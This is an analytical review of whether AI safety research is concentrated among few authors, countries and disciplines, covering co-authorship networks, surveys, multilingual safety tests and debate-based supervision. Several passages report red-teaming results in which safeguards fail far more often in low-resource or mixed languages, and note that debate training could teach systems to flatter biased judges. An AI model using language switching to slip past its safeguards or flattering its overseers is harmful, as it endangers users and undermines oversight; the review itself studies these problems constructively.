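The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the two communities depends on a small elite.

Their null models, however, support the reading that most of the dependence on a few authors comes from the shape of the network, in which some people have far more co-authors than others. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the top 1% still carry 52.9% of the paths, so the same few people would connect two arbitrary groups almost as often. The divide between safety and ethics adds about five percentage points to that share. With the links redrawn, the figure is 38.3%.

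Roytburg and Miller also removed the best-connected authors in stages and measured how many paths the top 5% still carried. They write that connectivity fell much faster than in the null models, but their figures show otherwise.

| Authors removed | Actual network | Labels shuffled | Links redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| 50 | 84.9% | 82.5% | 63.4% |
| 100 | 81.8% | 77.5% | 44.2% |
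| 150 | 64.3% | 59.8% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The share fell by 37 percentage points in the actual network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with redrawn links. The most dramatic result is that the share carried by the top 1% drops to zero after 100 removals, but this is probably automatic. The top 1% is 46 people, so removing the 100 best-connected people should remove all of them, and the share drops to zero in both null models too. The abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the table's 88.1% is for 5% of authors.

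Removing the 400 best-connected authors makes the two groups more separate. Homophily among authors rises from 83.1% to 90.7%, so the share of links that cross between the groups falls from about 17% to 9%. The removed authors evidently had more than their share of ties to the other group. But they make up 9% of the network, which is many more than a handful of people.

The divide also shows in the number of steps between authors, where co-authors are one step apart and a co-author's co-author is two steps away. Of the pairs with one author from each group, 16.9% were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% when the group labels were shuffled.

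| Steps | Two safety authors | Two ethics authors | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

At five steps, an ethics author is more likely to reach a safety author than another ethics author. So the gap at that distance partly reflects that ethics researchers are more loosely connected to one another than safety researchers are. At seven steps, the difference between pairs within a group and pairs across groups is no longer statistically significant. The divide is clearest at three steps, which is also closer to what most people mean by working together.

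### References between the two fields

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked in 3,555 papers for signs that researchers learn from each other without writing together. Their ethics papers are the full proceedings of AIES and FAccT since 2018. They took their safety papers from an earlier collection and added work from 35 laboratories and some individual researchers, including preprints that Roytburg and Miller left out.

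A language model rated each paper from 1 to 4 on two scales, how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, meaning they scored below 3 on both scales. Only 59 papers (1.7%) scored high on both. Another 72 combined the fields' concerns without discussing the differences between the fields, and 32 engaged directly with the other field without trying to combine their concerns.

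The 95.4% figure is weaker evidence of a divide than it seems. An ethics paper that uses a safety technique still gets the lowest engagement score unless it discusses the safety field's positions. Most research papers address a problem and have no reason to discuss relations between two communities. The disengaged papers also overlap in subject. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh sorted the risks and remedies in each paper into categories from two lists, one for each field, and 28% of the categories in disengaged safety papers came from the ethics list.

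The count of bridging papers is also uncertain. The researchers checked every paper that the model first placed outside the disengaged class, but only 100 of the more than 3,300 inside it. If the model misclassified 2% of the papers in that class, that would be 67 papers, more than all the bridging papers they found.

Simple references are a better guide to whether researchers know the other field exists. About 40% of the safety papers referred to AI ethics, and 25% of the ethics papers referred to AI safety. Many of these were passing mentions. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely to reject the other field's framing (1.48% against 0.34%), while safety papers were more likely to connect the two fields (2.14% against 1.19%). Both comparisons are based on a few dozen papers.

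The two fields overlap mostly on questions of values. Moral reasoning is a subject of 31% of the bridging papers and 10% of the disengaged ones. No bridging paper deals with robustness to attack, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers. Much technical work could still connect the fields, such as research on how protections interact. One safety paper in the collection proves that making a model both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone.

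AI safety and AI ethics research also show signs of converging. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared titles and abstracts by year and found that papers in the two fields had become more similar, mainly because safety papers had moved towards ethics. They caution that AI writing tools may be making papers sound alike.

### What researchers report, and joint conferences

Surveys can capture collaboration that never leads to a joint paper. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Seventy-seven of the 93 identified with more than one of four research areas: technical, sociotechnical (including psychology and other social science), governance, and normative (mostly philosophy). Technical researchers reported significantly less collaboration than sociotechnical or governance researchers.

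The sample probably overstates how often researchers work across areas, because Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), which exists to bring these areas together. The lower figure for technical researchers is harder to dismiss, since even those who chose to attend this conference collaborated less.

The survey also asked what stops researchers from doing studies with human participants, which often require skills from outside computer science. On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated lack of time at 2.6, lack of money at 2.3 and lack of collaborators at 1.7. One interviewee said a computational paper cost under $1,000, while another had been unable to fund a $300,000 study of how people work with AI. Others described advisers who discouraged such work. A doctoral student whose adviser cared mainly about benchmarks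 planned to "shoehorn in" other subjects while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research.

Organisers have tried for years to bring safety and ethics researchers together. *Minding the Gap*, a 2019 NeurIPS workshop, addressed the gaps between research on fairness, safety and ethics, and MINT Lab's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* later gathered safety and ethics researchers at Stanford. IASEAI, a larger attempt, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, according to *IASEAI '25* (2025) by CAIP, an American AI policy group. The second drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*.

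IASEAI's proceedings, published in July 2026, list 58 items. They include tests of whether advanced models can act by stealth, a legal analysis of the EU's AI Act, a study of AI in mental health support and a comparison of AI companies' environmental policies with their actual impact. The volume covers many disciplines, but each paper could still come from a team within a single discipline. Roytburg and Miller, whose study appears in the volume, point out that IASEAI's own call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks.

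Some of the researchers Bo and colleagues interviewed welcomed the conference but thought it still favoured safety. One said that the safety groups "have money and presence", and another said that the attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year". These are individual impressions of a new event. A firmer test would be whether attendees later write more papers with the other community than similar researchers who stay away, but none of these studies measured this.

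## Whether the concentration does harm

The argument that concentration harms AI safety research has three premises:

1. Who does the research affects which risks they study and how they define safety.
2. The subjects they leave out matter for safety.
3. Wider participation would bring those subjects in.

The argument that this concentration does harm fails if any of three assumptions is false. If researchers in Nairobi would choose the same subjects as researchers in Berkeley, the field loses some labour by their absence but no ideas. If the neglected subjects are trivial, neglecting them does little harm. And if newcomers get no influence over what the field studies, it will still neglect those subjects after they join. The argument also has to be tested separately for countries and disciplines, because a psychologist in Boston and a computer scientist in Lagos would contribute different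 things.

### Whether location changes the agenda

Shrestha and colleagues argue that the researchers who dominate a field influence which harms others treat as central and which benchmarks and definitions spread. But they counted who wrote the papers on AI bias, and those counts don't show how the papers would have differed if other people had written them.

Interviews provide slightly more direct evidence. For *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) asked 14 experts in ten countries to define five common AI ethics values in their own cultural context. Participants described privacy as something a community shares, transparency as a way to earn trust more than a technical disclosure, and fairness as access and representation more than equal outcomes. No country had more than three participants, so the interviews can't show what people in Bangladesh or Nigeria generally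 think. Only one participant was American and one was French, so we also don't know whether experts in the leading countries would have answered very differently.

Policy documents show clearer differences in priorities. According to Okolo and Raji, the African Union's 2024 AI strategy lists environmental damage, system-level problems such as bias, structural problems such as unemployment, and threats to African values, including the loss of local knowledge. The 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias and environmental effects. Location could explain the difference, but so could purpose, since one document is a government strategy and the other is a scientific review.

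African researchers who write about safety may start from the same broad list of risks as researchers elsewhere. Segun and colleagues use the same three headings as the 2025 edition of the international report: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Their examples are different, and include police facial recognition in Uganda and AI-generated hate speech during Ethiopia's Tigray war. Chinese papers on frontier safety also cover many of the same problems as American and British ones. Location therefore seems to change researchers' examples and priorities more than their basic idea of what could go wrong. This can still matter a great deal, because a safety test covers only the examples its designers thought to include.

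### Safety outside English

The best evidence that the field has left out something important concerns language. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 papers on the safety of large language models. Of those from 2024, 118 covered only English and 35 (23%) covered other languages.

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests mostly with English examples, and the refusals often don't carry over to other languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies of the problem. In one from 2023, the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-4 failed on up to 79% of harmful requests in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on, compared with under 15% in high-resource ones.

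Four tests published in 2026 provide more recent evidence: *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, *LSR*, *IndicSafe*, and a joint exercise by government institutes. Vij, Chua and colleagues describe the joint exercise in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

| Test | Models | Languages | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Translational Note* | Llama 3.1 8B | English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba, Tagalog | Unsafe responses: 0 of 75 in English, 35 of 375 (9.3%) in the others |
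| *LSR* | Gemini 2.5 Flash | English, Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa, Igala | Refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 35% to 55% in the others |
| *IndicSafe* | Ten models | 12 Indic languages | 18.7% of 60,000 responses unsafe |
| Vij and colleagues | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | English and nine others | Acceptable responses in every language within about 10–15% of English |

The gap is in the same direction in all three tests that include English, but its size varies. It is largest in *LSR*, which used only 14 requests per language, so each request moves the refusal rate by seven percentage points. A refusal rate of 90% is about 13 of the 14 requests, and 35% is about five. The difference between English and Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers, is probably too large to be chance, but the difference between English and Yoruba could be due to chance.

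*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* found no failures in 75 English requests, which is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 5%. Each of the other languages had between five and eight failures, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any comparison between two languages.

A model's poor command of a language can also distort these tests. *A Translational Note* excluded requests about copyrighted material because the model could reproduce English song lyrics but couldn't write fluent Yoruba ones. Counting those requests would have made the model look safer in Yoruba when it was only less capable. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) similarly warns that tests often confuse unsafe behaviour with basic grammatical failure.

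*IndicSafe* suggests that a developer's choices matter as much as the language. Across the same 12 languages, 84% of Grok-3's responses were safe, while 49.5% of Qwen's were unsafe. Some developers have therefore managed much better than others in these languages, although the figures don't measure a gap with English.

In the joint exercise, English responses on privacy were worse than those in the best other language, by about 8% for one model and 14% for the other. When the institutes tested attempts to get around the safeguards, only about half of the responses in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili were acceptable for at least one of the models. The Kiswahili result fits the idea that safeguards are weak where few researchers work, but the Japanese result doesn't, since Japan has more safety articles per AI researcher than any other country in the Zeki data.

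Weak safeguards can have practical consequences for people who use these languages. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a study in which a model answering in Hausa presented toxic local products as safe. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* reports that safeguards failed on about 9% of harmful requests in English but about 69% of those that mixed languages. Many Indians mix Hindi and English in ordinary conversation, so they may have weaker protection even when they aren't trying to evade safeguards. Corrections developers make in English also often fail to carry over to Hindi, Tamil and Kannada.

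This evidence supports the premise that neglected subjects matter, but it is much weaker evidence of why researchers neglected them. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute the failures to several causes, including the small amount of training text in some languages and a shortage of examples from native speakers. More safety researchers in Nigeria could help supply those examples, but wouldn't by themselves increase the amount of Igala text online. Companies may also invest less in languages whose speakers spend less on their products. Showing that researchers' location caused the neglect would require comparing how often otherwise similar researchers in different countries study languages besides English.

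### Where local knowledge changed a result

The joint exercise is the clearest case of wider participation changing a finding. Singapore's institute led it and ran the two models in all ten languages. A third model then judged whether each response was acceptable, and the participating institutes had people check the judgements in the languages they knew. The human and automated judgements differed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Where they differed, Vij and colleagues used the human judgement, so these checks changed the published results.

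Most often, the model under test had opened with a warning and then given harmful information anyway. In one example, a user asked about DNA-testing a lock of a named man's hair. The automated judge accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, while the human annotator thought its tone and detail encouraged the test. Spotting this takes careful reading more than knowledge of a region, and the automated judge made the same mistake in English. But the annotators' other observations did depend on local knowledge, such as their explanation that models often avoid a direct refusal in Japanese, Korean, French and Farsi because it would seem impolite.

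Those annotators didn't have to live where the language is spoken. Australia's institute ran its own test in Mandarin, and Canada's analysed the Cantonese responses, so the Cantonese work would count as Canadian by affiliation. The Canadian team used the Hong Kong dialect but judged the responses by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some requests meant to test misuse no longer did. It also found that unacceptable responses were about as common in Cantonese as in English. These tests are good evidence for including people who know a language and its setting, but much weaker evidence for spreading research across more countries.

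The 2025 Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge covered more of Asia. According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), the challenge tested models in ten Asia-Pacific languages with participants from nine countries, and used categories of cultural bias suited to the region. Testers broke through the safeguards more often in regional languages than in English.

Local knowledge can help to fix failures as well as find them. Lemofouet and colleagues describe LionGuard 2, a content filter for Singapore trained on local categories of harm and on text that mixes English with other languages. It outperformed commercial filters on 17 benchmarks, and adding simple translations to its training data made it worse. But another study in the review found that, for most low-resource languages, translating text into English before checking it for toxicity worked better than using multilingual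 filters. Perhaps English tools are good enough for insults and threats that translate well, while harms specific to one place need local examples.

### The case for social scientists

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, then at OpenAI, is the best-known argument about concentration by discipline. They start from the problem that nobody can write human values down as complete rules. To align AI systems with those values, developers instead ask people many questions about which answers are better and train the systems on the replies. The systems can therefore learn mistakes in the replies. People are biased, lack specialist knowledge and have limited reasoning ability, and some answers are correct only within a particular community.

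Irving and Askell used a method called debate to show why this requires research on people. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers, and a human judge picks the winner. Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday, and one system suggests Alaska and the other Bali. The system arguing for Alaska says the person's passport won't arrive in time for a trip to Bali. The other replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first system has no further objection, Bali wins. The judge doesn't need to know about passport services in advance, because each system can win by exposing the other's mistakes.

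Debate is meant to make telling the truth the winning strategy, but whether it does depends on the judge. A judge who gives up a bias when someone points it out could reach better answers than they would alone. But if the judge enjoys hearing their bias confirmed, they will reward whichever system flatters it, and training will then make the systems better at flattery. Irving and Askell suspected that debate would work only with judges above some threshold of ability, though they called this only an intuition.

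Finding that threshold is a problem for psychologists, who can start before the AI exists by having people play the debaters. Irving and Askell thought most AI safety researchers lacked the background to design such experiments. They wanted help from experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics and political science, among other fields.

The response has been modest. In *AI safety needs social scientists*, OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Irving and Askell invited social scientists to apply for full-time jobs there. But *Social scientists interested in AI safety*, a blog post by a computational cognitive scientist with relevant training, later estimated that such jobs came up at most twice a year across the field. One applicant for a similar job at DeepMind reported that early interviews covered neural networks and coding but not research on people. This fits Silva's finding that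 only about 1% of safety papers at conferences include studies of people.

Researchers have nevertheless begun to run the experiments that Irving and Askell wanted. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with strong prior beliefs about COVID-19 judged AI debates on factual claims about the disease. They were right 70.1% of the time, compared with 78.5% for AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs. That result might favor replacing the human judges, whereas *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) favors keeping them. The 2026 study covered ten scientific and technological discoveries and included five experiments with 507 people. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) is more pessimistic about the method.

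The studies used different questions and judges, so they may not conflict. They support Irving and Askell's main point, that whether debate works depends partly on human psychology and that only experiments can settle it. This is stronger evidence for the premise about neglected disciplines than any comparable evidence about countries, because it concerns a method for supervising the most advanced systems. It doesn't prove that social scientists must do the work. Computer scientists can learn to run experiments on people, though they would probably learn faster with a psychologist on the team.

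### Studying the organisations around a model

Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to help with an existing technical programme. The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, thought the programme itself was too narrow. In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), written while the British government was preparing the Bletchley summit, they called the prevailing technical agenda "inadequate to address critical questions" and argued for a sociotechnical approach. Lazar explains in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that this means placing the risks of a technical system in the context of the wider social systems it belongs to.

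Official bodies have adopted the word "sociotechnical", as the references in Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* (2026) show. The American standards agency NIST called AI systems "inherently socio-technical" in January 2023, six months before Lazar and Nelson's article appeared, so the article can't have prompted that. The British AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, included "sociotechnical infrastructure" in its stated aims in January 2024.

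It is less clear that research has changed. Stanford HAI (2024), reporting on a workshop about sociotechnical safety that Lazar helped organise, described a field in which AI companies and nonprofits with effective-altruist funding produced much of the research, increasingly with academics. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), from a laboratory at Delft University of Technology, made a similar complaint about the *International AI Safety Report*.

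*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gives a better idea of what the technical agenda leaves out. It draws lessons from past disasters, in which the organisation around a technology often contributed to the failure. Its recommendations include senior posts for safety staff, rewards for people who habitually raise doubts, and critical reviews after accidents and near misses. These practices are relevant even to someone who cares only about catastrophic risks, since a company can have excellent tests and ignore the results. But the evidence comes from other industries, and nobody has shown how much these practices would reduce the risks of AI.

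Some critics think that broadening the field conflates problems that have little in common. Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* quotes Mike Solana, a venture capital executive, who objected to treating human extinction and the diversity of people in AI-generated pictures as one subject. He has a point about the label, because a grant for "AI safety" could go to either. But the case for studying organisations doesn't depend on merging the two, since researchers can ask why a company might ignore a warning about either one.

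### Objections to wider participation

A researcher's country probably doesn't matter for much of the technical work on risks that would threaten people everywhere, such as loss of control or an engineered pandemic. None of the language studies suggests that a laboratory in Nairobi would detect a deceptive model that one in Berkeley would miss. Language does matter for safeguards against misuse, because anyone who can reach a model can write to it in any language it understands. A model that will help with something dangerous in Swahili can therefore endanger people who don't speak Swahili. Segun and colleagues add that the effects of a universal risk would still be unequal, which matters for research on how to prepare for it.

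It may also be more useful to work near the leading companies, where researchers can see unreleased models and persuade developers to fix what they find. Proximity does help, but not with all the work. The tests of Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 used models that anyone with suitable computers can download. Distance matters more for repairs, since only Google can change the safeguards in its Gemini service. It might be sensible for people in many places to look for failures, provided the companies have some reason to listen to them.

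A small field may gain from gathering in a few places, where people hear quickly about each other's failed experiments and new staff learn from experienced ones. These gains are plausible, and it would be foolish to break up a good team just to spread researchers more evenly. But they mostly apply to dedicated safety organisations, since university research is already spread over many campuses. Returns also diminish as papers on the same subject accumulate. With 118 English-only papers and 35 on other languages in a single year, researchers may well learn more from one more paper on a neglected language than from one more on English.

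A similar objection applies to disciplines. The cognitive scientist who wrote about jobs for social scientists would rather recruit mathematicians for theoretical safety research than try to attract people from other fields, because people whose interests are closer to the central problems will probably do better work on them. That seems reasonable for theory but less convincing for debate, where the judge's psychology is one of the central problems.

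The most serious difficulty for the argument is that adding contributors doesn't necessarily change what a field studies. An eight-person committee from universities and institutes in the United States, China, Singapore and Canada drafted *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) from existing research agendas. Participants at a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries then commented on the draft. The published version acknowledges that technical solutions aren't enough for safety but still leaves out policy research.

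Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by the network of safety institutes. They distinguish control over a test's design from control over the computers, data, money and model access it needs. African researchers often supplied data, language skills and tasks while institutions elsewhere controlled the rest. Projects that controlled the design but not the resources were at most partly independent.

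Kenya's role in the joint tests has grown but remains limited. It began by annotating responses. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the work. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models in any of the three tests. Canada, France and South Korea weren't among the countries that ran models in the multilingual exercise either, so the division isn't simply between rich and poor countries. Kenya's new tasks show that a country can contribute usefully without leading, but it is unclear whether Kenya could have repeated the exercise by itself.

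So wider participation is more likely to change the agenda if it comes with a budget, access to models and the freedom to publish. Twelve projects are too few to show how much of each is needed. Adan and colleagues also chose projects with enough public documentation to analyse, which may leave out the groups with the fewest resources.

Some people who work on AI in the Global South have a more basic objection: the field has the wrong priorities, and joining it would not help. The experts Oguine and colleagues interviewed worried about companies that take data and cultural knowledge without consent, and about communities that have no control over the systems they use. Adding African authors to papers about deceptive models would not address either problem. Galdon Clavell and Magaard complain that the safety institutes concentrate on frontier models and have no mandate to examine systems already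 in use. They argue that the main shortages are of money and demand for audits, and they want development banks and philanthropists to require independent evaluation of the AI they fund.

They give an example from their own organisation's work, an audit of a system that scored 3.9 million children in a Latin American country for their risk of harm. The audit found that the system mostly detected poverty and often scored children who were absent from its training data. The client never released the report, so other researchers can't check the findings. If the findings are right, this is a serious failure that no test of a frontier model would reveal.

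This objection counts against one remedy but supports the rest of the argument, because it implies that different people would study different things and that what they study would matter. The dispute is also partly about what to call AI safety. An audit of the child-welfare system would fit ETO's definition but not the conference tracker's. Segun and colleagues take a middle position, proposing an African institute that would work with a broader idea of safety.

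### A fair say and better research

People often support wider participation because they think those who bear a risk should have a say in how others manage it, a reason unrelated to the quality of research. Okolo and Raji point out that many countries have to use AI systems designed elsewhere and increasingly follow rules written elsewhere, such as those of the European Union. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* calls weak safeguards in other languages a matter of fairness and participation as well as a technical problem.

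The fairness argument can hold even if none of the three premises does. Even if wider participation would not improve a single experiment, people in Ghana could still object to a few companies and governments deciding without them how much risk is acceptable. The research argument can also hold where fairness isn't satisfied.

| Change | Effect on research | Say for affected people |
|---|---|---|
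| A company in California hires Hausa speakers to test its model | Probably finds more failures | None |
| Kenya's institute gets a vote on what the next joint exercise tests | Depends on what it chooses | Some, through the government |
| A development bank requires audits of the AI it funds | Probably finds more failures | Little, unless those affected help to set the terms |

Fairness mostly concerns decisions about which harms come first, how much risk is acceptable and when a model is safe enough to release. It is a weaker reason to want an even distribution of papers. People in Accra don't lose a say in those decisions when a laboratory in Pittsburgh publishes a new way to interpret neural networks, but they may if the laboratory's funders also decide which risks governments hear about.

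A researcher or an official from a country doesn't automatically speak for its people. According to Segun and colleagues, activists in Zimbabwe fear that the authorities will use facial recognition cameras for surveillance. A seat for Zimbabwe's government on an international body wouldn't necessarily give those activists a voice. Stanford Ethics in Society's account of the Stanford workshop describes community advocacy groups as a notable omission from much work on AI safety, although the participants were unsure what role such groups should have.

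The fairness argument hardly applies to disciplines. Psychologists and lawyers aren't a population that AI puts at special risk, and no discipline has a right to a share of the field. The case for including them depends on whether they would improve the research. For countries, the fairness argument could remain even if the argument about research quality weakened. If developers made their models equally safe in Hausa and English, the best evidence that geographic concentration harms research would disappear, but Hausa speakers would still have as strong a claim to a say in what those models may do.
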